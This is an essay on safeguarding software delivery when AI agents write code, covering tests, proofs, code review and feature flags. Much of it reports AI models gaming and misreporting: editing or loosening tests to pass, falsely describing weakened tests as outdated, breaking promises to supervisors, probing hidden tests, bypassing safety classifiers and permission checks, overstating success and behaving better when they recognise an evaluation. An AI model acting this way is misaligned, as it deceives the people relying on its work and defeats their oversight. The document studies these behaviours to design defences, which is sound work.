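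IMVU's developers wrote all the tests themselves, with a testing expert to train them, according to a talk by Fitz summarised in *Continuous Deployment @IMVU (talk)* (dm3, 2010). IMVU did not rely on a separate department to keep the tests sound. Each change also had to pass thousands of tests that were independent of it, because other people had written them earlier without knowing what the change would be. Watte, in *Buildbot and Intermittent Tests*, an account of IMVU's later suite of 40,000 tests, points out that no developer could know them all. A developer could write a poor test for her own feature, but her change still had to pass the rest of the suite. She also had little reason to cheat, since she would have to deal with the broken feature afterwards.

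People weaken tests, sometimes for good reasons. Kowalczyk's *Summary of talk on continuous deployment* describes a team that could deploy only if every test passed, so editing failing tests that had gone out of date was part of the job. Some of IMVU's tests failed at random, so it began rerunning each failed test on another machine and ignoring the failure if the second run passed. A reader asked Watte whether this hid real bugs. An IMVU engineer conceded that the fault was often in the product, but said it should not hold up everyone else's work while a team investigated.

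An agent can undermine this arrangement in two ways. Like a person, it can misread the task and write the same mistake into both the code and the test. It can also game the test by making it pass without doing what the task requires. An agent with permission to edit the whole codebase can game anyone's tests, including the older ones that gave IMVU an independent check on new code.

### Why training can favour a pass over a solution

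AI companies improve their models' coding partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader (often a set of tests) scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the model passes by exploiting a gap in the tests, which researchers call reward hacking, it scores the same as if it had solved the problem, so training strengthens the exploit just as much.

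People also want good scores, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that they seldom cheat the way models do to get them. METR paid people to attempt the tasks it gives to models, with more money for better results, and knew of only one person who had cheated in that way. The comparison slightly understates how much people cheat, because they had simpler ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

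OpenAI's o3 model reward-hacked in 0.7% of METR's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, including in every run of one task. METR's leading explanation is that the model could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. An agent that works in a company's code can usually read the tests for that code too.

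Some of this happens even when the model can tell that the user wouldn't want it. After o3 had planned one exploit, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time.

### What happens when honest work cannot pass

In ordinary projects, it is hard to tell a gamed test from a legitimate repair. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by making tasks that no honest solution could pass. They took 349 real repair jobs from the SWE-bench benchmark and 103 short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. In one variant, they changed a single expected answer so that it contradicted the written task. In the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the repair jobs, they also confirmed that the known correct solution failed the altered tests.

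The models had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests unedited, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. A model that followed these instructions could not pass, so any pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair jobs with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the short problems with one altered answer. On the repair jobs with contradictory tests, Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods.

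These percentages measure how often a model cheats when it can pass the tests no other way. They do not describe everyday work, where most tests are correct and an honest fix exists. But an agent is in much the same position when it lacks the skill to pass a correct test.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the short problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the repair jobs, which are closer to real work, stricter wording lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Instructions helped even less in METR's tests. On one task, o3 planned a hack in most of 20 runs even when the prompt told it not to cheat. Part of the difference may be that METR's added lines mostly just forbade cheating or asked for the intended method, while the strictest wording in ImpossibleBench told the model to stop and report the problem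 instead.

### Whether training moves models towards the grader

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI to examine how this tendency develops. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished between the two by changing what the model had learned about the grader.

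The researchers took four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one harmless coding style and users who preferred another. A second copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies wrote in the grader's style, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers ran this test for three style choices and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law, which required 36 copies per version.

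Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preference more than earlier versions did. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less, so they had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

The researchers also tested a more serious conflict. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described a grader that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

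The public never used these versions of o3, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations. Safety training might reduce the tendency, or it might teach a model when graders reward honesty. The late version's honesty depended heavily on its information about the grader, which is worrying for a team that relies on tests because such good behaviour may not extend to work that the tests do not cover.

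### Rates in late 2026

Newer models cheat less on some of these measures. In *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne summarises results from a 2026 Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. On impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview 37.5%. When the models were told not to cheat, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20% respectively.

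Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task. It also reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched helper agents with the checks turned off. This low rate is reassuring about real use, but it covers only bypassed controls, not gamed tests.

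*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, cheated about 10% of the time on an unfinished benchmark designed to tempt models into shortcuts. The next-best model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. But on one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results, which come from a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

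If a model cheats less when it recognises a test, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary work. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) draws on the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema points out that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

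*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for two behaviours: overstating success and weakening monitoring or review. Both were common, and Transluce rated the behaviour in nearly 2% of sessions as severe. At that rate, a company running 500 agent sessions a day would have about ten severe cases daily. Rogero also found that studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, so a team cannot assume that the next model will solve the problem.

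### A weakened test, worked through

Suppose an online shop sells three items at $10 each and takes $6 off the order. The customer pays $24, or $8 an item. An old test checks that returning one item refunds $8. An agent rewrites the pricing code, and the new code refunds $10 because it ignores the discount. The test fails and blocks the deployment.

The agent can repair the code or change the test to accept the new result. It might change the expected refund from $8 to $10, or loosen the test so that any refund above zero passes. In the pull request, it describes the edit as updating an outdated test, which is sometimes a good reason to change one. The build passes, and the shop starts losing $2 on each such return.

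| Check | Expected refund changed to $10 | Any refund above zero accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that the tests run (coverage) | Misses it | Misses it |
| Planting faults to see whether the tests notice (mutation testing) | Misses it | Catches it |
| Running the old test on the new code | Catches it | Catches it |
| A separate test based on the shop's refund policy | Catches it | Catches it |
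| Server load and error counts after deployment | Misses it | Misses it |
| Average refund per item after deployment | May catch it, slowly | May catch it, slowly |

Coverage doesn't reveal the problem because the edited test still runs the same lines of code. Mutation testing exposes the loose test, which would pass despite almost any planted fault, but it scores the $10 test well because that test consistently enforces the wrong answer. The simplest effective check is to run the old test on the new code and stop if it fails. Someone then has to decide whether the shop's refund policy has changed.

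### Keeping the checks out of the agent's hands

Zhong and colleagues tested two ways of protecting tests. When they hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks, presumably because tests help to show what the code should do. When the models could read the tests but not change them, they did as well as before on the solvable tasks. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but models could still cheat in other ways. A team could let the agent read some tests and keep others hidden for the final check.

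Højmark and colleagues report that when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. The separation between an agent and its hidden tests therefore has to be technical, because telling the agent not to look is too weak.

Someone other than the agent also has to own the protected tests and approve the new expected value when the shop changes its refund policy. This brings back some of the separation between developers and testers that IMVU had removed, and approval requests will increase with the number of changes. A team can avoid the wait by letting the agent approve its own edits, but then the tests are no longer protected from the agent.

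Letting the agent stop and flag a task for a person has fewer drawbacks. In ImpossibleBench, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory repair tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Scores on solvable tasks dropped only slightly, so most teams should probably offer the option if someone will read the flags.

### Tests written from the specification

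Another remedy is to have a person or a second agent write tests from the task description, without seeing the code. This deals with honest misreadings as well as gaming, because the author of the code no longer decides what counts as correct. It works for the shop if the description explains how discounts affect refunds.

Many task descriptions leave out rules like the $8 refund, so the second author has to guess, and two agents that run on the same model may well make the same guess. An old test is often the only written record of such a rule, which is another reason to protect the old tests. An AI reviewer can also look for suspicious edits, but Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on the repair jobs.

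### Live measurements as a check

IMVU's automatic revert was more independent of the code's author than its test suite was, because an agent that can rewrite a test cannot change how customers behave. Startup Lessons Learned excerpts another of Fitz's posts, in which he argues that no automated tests are as "brutal, random, malicious, ignorant or aggressive" as a site's users taken together.

The check detects only harm that changes a measurement the team is monitoring, and only during the monitoring period. IMVU's script measured load and errors for about six minutes, and the shop's wrong refund would have changed neither. The team in Kowalczyk's notes later added business measurements to its monitoring, and a graph of average refunds might eventually reveal the loss. Comparing the old and new versions on live traffic makes such a difference easier to see, but only after some customers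 have received the faulty version.

### Proof as a gate

Unlike a test, which checks the cases its author chose, a formal proof covers every case its theorem describes. A useful theorem for the shop would be that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. The faulty code cannot satisfy this theorem, because three $10 refunds exceed the $24 the customer paid. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof, and a pipeline can reject any change that lacks a valid one.

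Machine-checked proofs suit agents well because nobody has to trust the proof's author. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes a nonsensical proof, since the checker will reject it and make the agent try again. He would prefer such a proof to human review of AI-generated code.

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most projects. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years. By contrast, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours.

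Even a valid proof can leave many possible failures unchecked. Suppose an agent proves that a library cannot crash with a memory error, but only for programs that run one task at a time and for inputs up to a set size. The proof would not cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or wrong answers returned without a crash. A proof about source code also usually depends on the compiler and hardware working correctly.

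Like the test, the theorem needs an independent author. An agent that chooses its own theorem could prove that no refund is negative, which is true of the faulty code but doesn't help the shop. The refund theorem fits in one sentence, though, so the shop's staff can check that it is the right one without reading the code or the proof.

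## Human approval and code review

Tests and proofs check only what someone has written down, so many teams also require a person to approve each change. Requiring more human approval is the obvious remedy after an outage involving an AI tool, but whether it works depends on who approves the change, what they know about it and how many other changes they have to review.

### Three kinds of approval

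A change advisory board is a committee from outside the team that meets regularly to decide which changes may go ahead. Its members usually see a summary of each change instead of the code. They may well notice that two departments plan to work on the same database on the same night, but would probably miss a refund formula that ignores a discount.

In peer review, a colleague reads the code itself before the author merges it. The colleague knows the system and can question the author directly, but often shares the team's assumptions.

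Senior sign-off requires a manager or an experienced engineer to approve a change. That person may remember failures the author has never heard of, but every organisation has few such people, and they have other work to do.

Any of these can satisfy segregation of duties, a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change. The rule is meant to prevent any one person from controlling a change from start to finish. Agents make it easy to break by accident. If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves the agent's pull request, the record shows an author and a separate approver, but only one person was involved. To prevent this, a team has to treat whoever gave the agent its task as an author.

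### Why DevOps turned against change boards

Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* analysed more than 9,200 responses to an early round of what became the DORA survey. Teams that needed outside approval to deploy were much slower, and the approval had only a "negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Teams that relied on peer review performed better.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined change approval again, with almost 1,000 respondents. It classed approval by a change board or senior manager as heavyweight. Respondents whose organisations required heavyweight approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and DORA found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It also found support for the idea that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often.

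DevOps practitioners concluded that a colleague should review each change while automated checks look for faults, and that boards should coordinate teams and settle business trade-offs. Forsgren, Humble and Kim put it more strongly in *Accelerate* (2018), writing that approval by an outside body "simply doesn't work" to increase stability. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes the passage.

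The surveys cannot support a claim that strong. DORA defines low performers partly by how slowly they deliver, and waiting for a board slows delivery, so the figure of 2.6 partly reflects that definition. The survey also recorded each organisation at a single moment, and DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after failures. If boards reduce failures but mostly troubled organisations adopt them, a survey might still find no difference in failures between organisations with boards and those without.

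The 2014 result is also weak evidence that approval boards have no benefit. Puppet Labs found that the change failure rate did not correlate with any specific practice it examined, including automated testing and version control. A measure that does not detect the benefit of automated testing could also miss a benefit from approval boards. The 2019 sample came through mailing lists, social media and respondents' own contacts, so it probably over-represents people who already favoured DevOps.

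The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined how a sample of banks and other financial firms managed technology changes in 2019. The firms' review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes put to them, and some rejected nothing all year. Even so, 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulator suggested that the boards were acting as "flight control" instead of checking quality, according to another law firm, Simmons & Simmons (*FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*).

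A board that approves nearly every change may still be useful, because teams may prepare more carefully when they expect questions. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance made more successful changes. Forrester, a business research firm, helps reconcile these findings in *The New Change Management*. It found that good change management correlated strongly with better availability, but sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the change failure rate.

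The evidence is fairly good that sending every change to outsiders for approval slows work and adds little safety. There is much less evidence on approval by people who understand the change, a practice DevOps kept.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in early March 2026. According to internal documents reported by Business Insider, an outage on 2 March lost nearly 120,000 orders, and Amazon's AI tool Q was a primary contributor. The documents put the losses from another outage, on 5 March, at 6.3 million orders and don't attribute any role in it to AI. The outage linked to AI therefore accounted for less than 2% of the orders lost in the two outages.

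The public argument was nevertheless mostly about AI, partly because the outages followed a December 2025 incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026, in Fortune) describes a Financial Times report about a document Amazon staff had prepared for a meeting on the outages. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the line before the meeting.

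Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, wrote to staff that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI. According to CNBC, he also promised in the note to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. Business Insider reported that this took the form of 90-day rules requiring a second person to review any change to about 335 systems.

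In its reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. This denial is compatible with the 90-day rules if those rules applied to everyone who changed the 335 systems, whether or not they used AI.

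If Amazon's account is right, an engineer already stood between the AI tool and production and could have rejected its advice, but didn't. A second person would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked the advice against another source. Asking the same tool the same question would probably have produced the same wrong answer.

Amazon blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have. If that diagnosis is right, limiting how far mistakes can spread and correcting the wiki would help more than requiring another approval.

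### Whether two-person review brings the board back

The 90-day rules look like one of the common pitfalls listed in DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*: "Responding to problems by adding more process." According to the guidance, extra process delays changes and makes each release larger.

But the same guidance recommends peer review for every change and extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. Two-person review fits this advice as long as the second person knows the system and reads the actual change. Amazon also limited its rules to critical systems and set an end date, whereas the boards that DevOps opposed often handled every change indefinitely. The rules therefore seem closer to restoring a basic control than to bringing back those boards.

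Amazon's review rules could still end up working like an approval board, causing delays without much benefit, if the reviewers are too senior or too far from the work to follow the code, or if the rules spread to low-risk systems. Amazon could check for this by recording how often the second reviewer stops or alters a change, and what the fault would have done. Some of the British firms could have learned from such a record that their boards had not stopped anything in a year.

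### Why review saturates

Reviewers can read only so much in a day, and waiting times rise sharply before reviewers reach that limit. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle an average of 50 changes a day. If changes arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard queueing model gives the mean time in days from submission to approval as 1 ÷ (50 − arrivals per day).

| Changes arriving per day | Mean time to approval | Average number in review |
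|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 day | 1 |
| 40 | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 45 | 0.2 day | 9 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 60 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a day |

Going from 40 to 49 changes a day adds less than a quarter to the work but makes the wait ten times as long, because reviewers can't save free time from a quiet hour for a busy one. When they have almost no free time, every burst of work leaves a backlog that takes days to clear. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but waits typically rise steeply near full capacity in queues with irregular arrivals.

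A team whose reviewers are busy 80% of the time can therefore absorb less than a 25% increase in changes, and agents can easily produce more than that. Requiring two reviewers for every change would halve the team's capacity to 25 changes a day, well below the 40 that arrive. If only a tenth of changes needed a second reviewer, the 40 changes would take 44 reviews, and the mean time per review would rise from 0.1 days to about 0.17. This is a good reason to restrict the two-reviewer rule to the most critical systems, as Amazon did.

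The backlog may never appear, because reviewers under pressure can read less. If the team can review 50 changes a day at about ten minutes each, approving 200 a day leaves two and a half minutes for each. Every change still has a recorded approval and the dashboard shows no delay, but the approvals are much weaker evidence that reviewers checked the code carefully. A manager who looks only at waiting time could mistake this for an efficient team, whereas the longer waits that Faros found on teams that used AI heavily would be visible.

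Telling reviewers to be careful with AI-written code may not help either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed code that people had written, some of it labelled as the work of an AI model. The developers looked at the labelled code for longer, but the distance their eyes jumped between points gave no sign of a more thorough review. Some of the extra time may have come from distrust alone. The prompt that had supposedly produced the code was a more useful aid, since reviewers could compare the request with the result.

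### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

With an AI reviewer, human reading speed no longer limits review, but the reviewer may fail on the same changes as the agent that wrote them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes and 50 of them contain an error. If the reviewer misses 20% of errors, whatever caused them, 10 faulty changes get through. If it shares the agent's blind spots and misses 70% of the agent's errors, 35 get through.

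A team could easily overlook the difference, because the reviewer may catch 80% of errors in either case if the team tests it on errors that people made.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give one-third. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Progress in AI therefore does not by itself make models better at checking each other.

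These figures start from cases in which both models are already wrong. A team also needs to know how often the reviewer fails when the author has failed. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is

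p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example, p₁ is the author's 5% and p₂ is the reviewer's 20%, so the first term is 1%. A correlation of only about 0.29 brings the total to 3.5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of 15 openly available models, which would give 3.2%. Their models judged short true-or-false claims rather than code, so this shows only that a modest correlation can undo most of the benefit of a second check.

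Teams often try to avoid the problem by choosing a reviewer model from a different company. In one of the study's comparisons, based on judgements read from the models' internal activity, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. Adding reviewers also has limits. Gorbett and colleagues cite research in which nine leading models, acting as judges, gave only about two votes' worth of independent information.

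*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, using code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run anything and had to submit a final program, either the original or a corrected one. Hidden tests then showed which programs worked.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs still faulty after review | Working programs broken by review |
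|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 12 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 7 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 failed to correct 36% of its own faulty programs, and Claude failed to correct 21% of them. GPT-5.5 may have overlooked the same kinds of errors when reviewing as when writing, but Claude was also the better programmer, which could explain the gap on its own.

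The result was different for Claude's faulty programs, though there were only ten of them. Each reviewer left seven uncorrected, so a reviewer from another company had no advantage. A strong author has already solved the problems that most models can solve, so its remaining errors are in problems that are hard for nearly every model. As authors improve, teams should expect fewer errors, but ones that are harder on average for reviewers to find.

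When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it also broke 13 working ones and repaired only three faulty ones. A team can avoid much of this harm by letting the reviewer comment but not edit, or by rerunning the tests after every edit.

For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus found an average of 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using a different model than the one that wrote the work. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Opus. Song, the study's only author, excluded one run because its records were unreliable.

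Taken together, these studies suggest choosing the most capable reviewer available and treating a different developer as a smaller, less certain advantage.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of AI code review so far. They searched the history of 98 open-source projects for bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. An AI reviewer then examined that pull request without being told that it contained a bug. The reviewer succeeded if one of its five most important comments identified the bug.

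The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. At the 5% error rate of the earlier example, it would let 1.4% of changes through with a bug. Newer models have come out since.

Several things make that estimate optimistic for agents' code. The pull requests go back to 2015, so people wrote much of the code, and the test included few cases where an AI author and an AI reviewer could share a blind spot. The test also includes only bugs that somebody eventually found. On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Fewer than a quarter of the bugs in the private codebases were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so the reviewer more often needed to know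 how the rest of the system worked.

*SWE-PRBench* (2026), which tested older models, reported much worse results. None of its eight models found more than 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. It measures agreement with reviewers' comments, whereas Yang and colleagues count confirmed bugs. Reviewers' comments include matters of taste, which a model can miss and still be good at finding bugs.

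People and AI together found 82.1% of the bugs, but this figure was calculated rather than measured in an experiment. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs before the merge, and the AI found 64.2% of the other half, which adds about 32 percentage points. The total holds only if reviewers who see the AI's comments still find every bug they found without them. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study that gives reason to doubt this. In that study, AI-generated reviews drew expert developers' attention to more minor issues but did not help them find more serious ones or save them time.

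AI comments also take time to read. Opus 5 made about six per pull request, so a team with 40 changes a day could have around 250 to assess. The benchmark does not measure how many of the comments are false alarms.

The reviewers failed mostly through poor judgement. Across the six large frontier models tested, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the author had described its behaviour as intended in both a code comment and the pull request description. Choosing another model cannot fix this kind of shared error, because the reviewer picks up the author's mistake from the author's explanation. Agents write such explanations fluently whether or not the code is right. Running the code would be a better check, but the reviewers spent only 8% of their steps doing so.

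Some researchers think people should stop reviewing code altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, but concedes that an author and reviewer from the same model family may have the same blind spots. Its main remedy is to run several independent agents, perhaps on different models, and require them all to agree. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in the code for the reviewing agent.

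The test results offer little support for the remedy. Yang and colleagues found that combining three reviews from different models worked no better than combining three from the same model. The mixed-model reviews found 66.8% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge, compared with 68.0% for the same-model reviews. For bugs that people had missed, the figures were 52.8% and 53.6%. These ensembles pooled their findings instead of voting on approval, so they are not an exact test of the remedy. But if different models had very different blind spots, the mixed-model reviews should have found more bugs. Asking a single model for a more complete list of problems usually helped more and cost far less.

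People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. In the same study, people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at spotting severe bugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can approve a change alone only when the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm, and that a person accountable for the result should decide on all other changes.

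That division would also keep the queue manageable. If agents submit 200 changes a day and AI reviewers can safely handle 80% of them, people have 40 left to read, and the team in the queueing example would approve each one in a tenth of a day on average. This depends on how the team sorts the changes. An agent that rates the risk of its own work can also decide whether a person reviews it, so the team should sort changes by facts the agent cannot alter, such as which systems a change touches and what permissions it needs.

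## Feature flags

Feature flags separate deployment from release, as they did at Flickr, so code can be in production before users can reach it. A reviewer's mistake does less damage if the faulty code has not yet been released. If agents write most of the code, people could let it into production fairly quickly and save their attention for its release to users.

### One check in the code

In the code, a feature flag is a named value that the program checks to decide which of two pieces of code to run. Suppose the online shop with the faulty refunds had put its rewritten formula behind a flag:

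```
if flag_is_on("new_refunds", customer):
    return new_refund(order)
else:
    return old_refund(order)
```

Both formulas are in production, but every customer gets the old one while the flag is off. The check depends on the customer, so the shop can turn the flag on for just its own staff or 1% of buyers. If the new formula pays out too much, someone turns the flag off and the next refund uses the old formula.

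Hodgson's *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (2017) sorts flags into four kinds by how long they last and how often their value changes.

| Use | Name | Who gets the feature | Usual life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding unfinished work | Release toggle | Nobody, then everybody | A week or two |
| Testing on some users | Experiment toggle | A random group | Hours to weeks |
| Limiting access | Permissioning toggle | Chosen users, such as staff or paying customers | Up to several years |
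| Switching off a failing part | Ops toggle | Everybody, until an operator turns it off | Mostly short, but a few stay almost indefinitely |

The long-lived switches in the last row are kill switches. One retailer that Hodgson advised used them to turn off many inessential parts of its purchase pages just before a product launch that it expected to bring heavy traffic. The first two uses are the most common. In a survey of 20 practitioners, *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) found that 19 used flags to hide partly completed features, 19 to release features gradually and 17 to run experiments.

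The same line of code can serve as a feature flag or as an ordinary configuration option. Meinicke, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Differences and Commonalities between Feature Flags and Configuration Options*, interviewed nine specialists about how the two differ. A configuration option gives a user or customer a lasting choice, such as how much data a database stores on each page. A flag helps developers roll out a change, and they should delete it once the rollout is over. In practice, a flag that controlled the release of a new feature may become an option for premium customers. The specialists usually kept no record of which purpose each flag served, so a colleague who finds one a year later can't easily tell whether it is safe to delete.

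A flag often just hides an action that a permission would block. Hodgson observes that an unreleased feature may already be live at a web address that users have no link to. Few customers will guess the address, but an agent that can read the code can find it. TMAP's *Feature toggles*, a guide for software testers, warns against confusing flags that open a feature to chosen users with authorisation rules.

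### Knight Capital and the reused flag

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a flag. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US securities regulator (the SEC) penalised the firm, reconstructs what happened.

Knight's order router had a function named Power Peg, which sent a customer's order to the market as a series of smaller orders. A counter stopped the function once the smaller orders had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the rest of the program could still call it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and did not retest the function.

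Seven years later, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. Knight's developers reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that setting the flag to "yes" would select the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the update on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

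The programme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion by mistake.

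While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This made matters worse because orders still arrived with the flag set to "yes", which made the restored old code run Power Peg on those servers too.

Rollback usually helps because the old version is safe. At Knight, though, the flag's meaning depended on which version a server was running, so the engineers needed to clear the flag before restoring the old code. Even that might not have stopped the orders that Power Peg was already repeating. An off switch for the whole router would have stopped them, but Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss.

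### Google Cloud and the missing flag

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 happened partly because its engineers hadn't added a feature flag. Pingoru, a service that tracks outages, reproduces Google's own report in *Google Cloud incident* (2025).

Google's Service Control program checks whether each request to the company's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check and installed it region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the new code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared in the database, and none did. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, such a policy arrived with some fields accidentally blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

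Google's engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code did have a "red button", a kill switch for that one check. It was ready to roll out about 25 minutes after the outage began and was fully rolled out within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. One large region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database.

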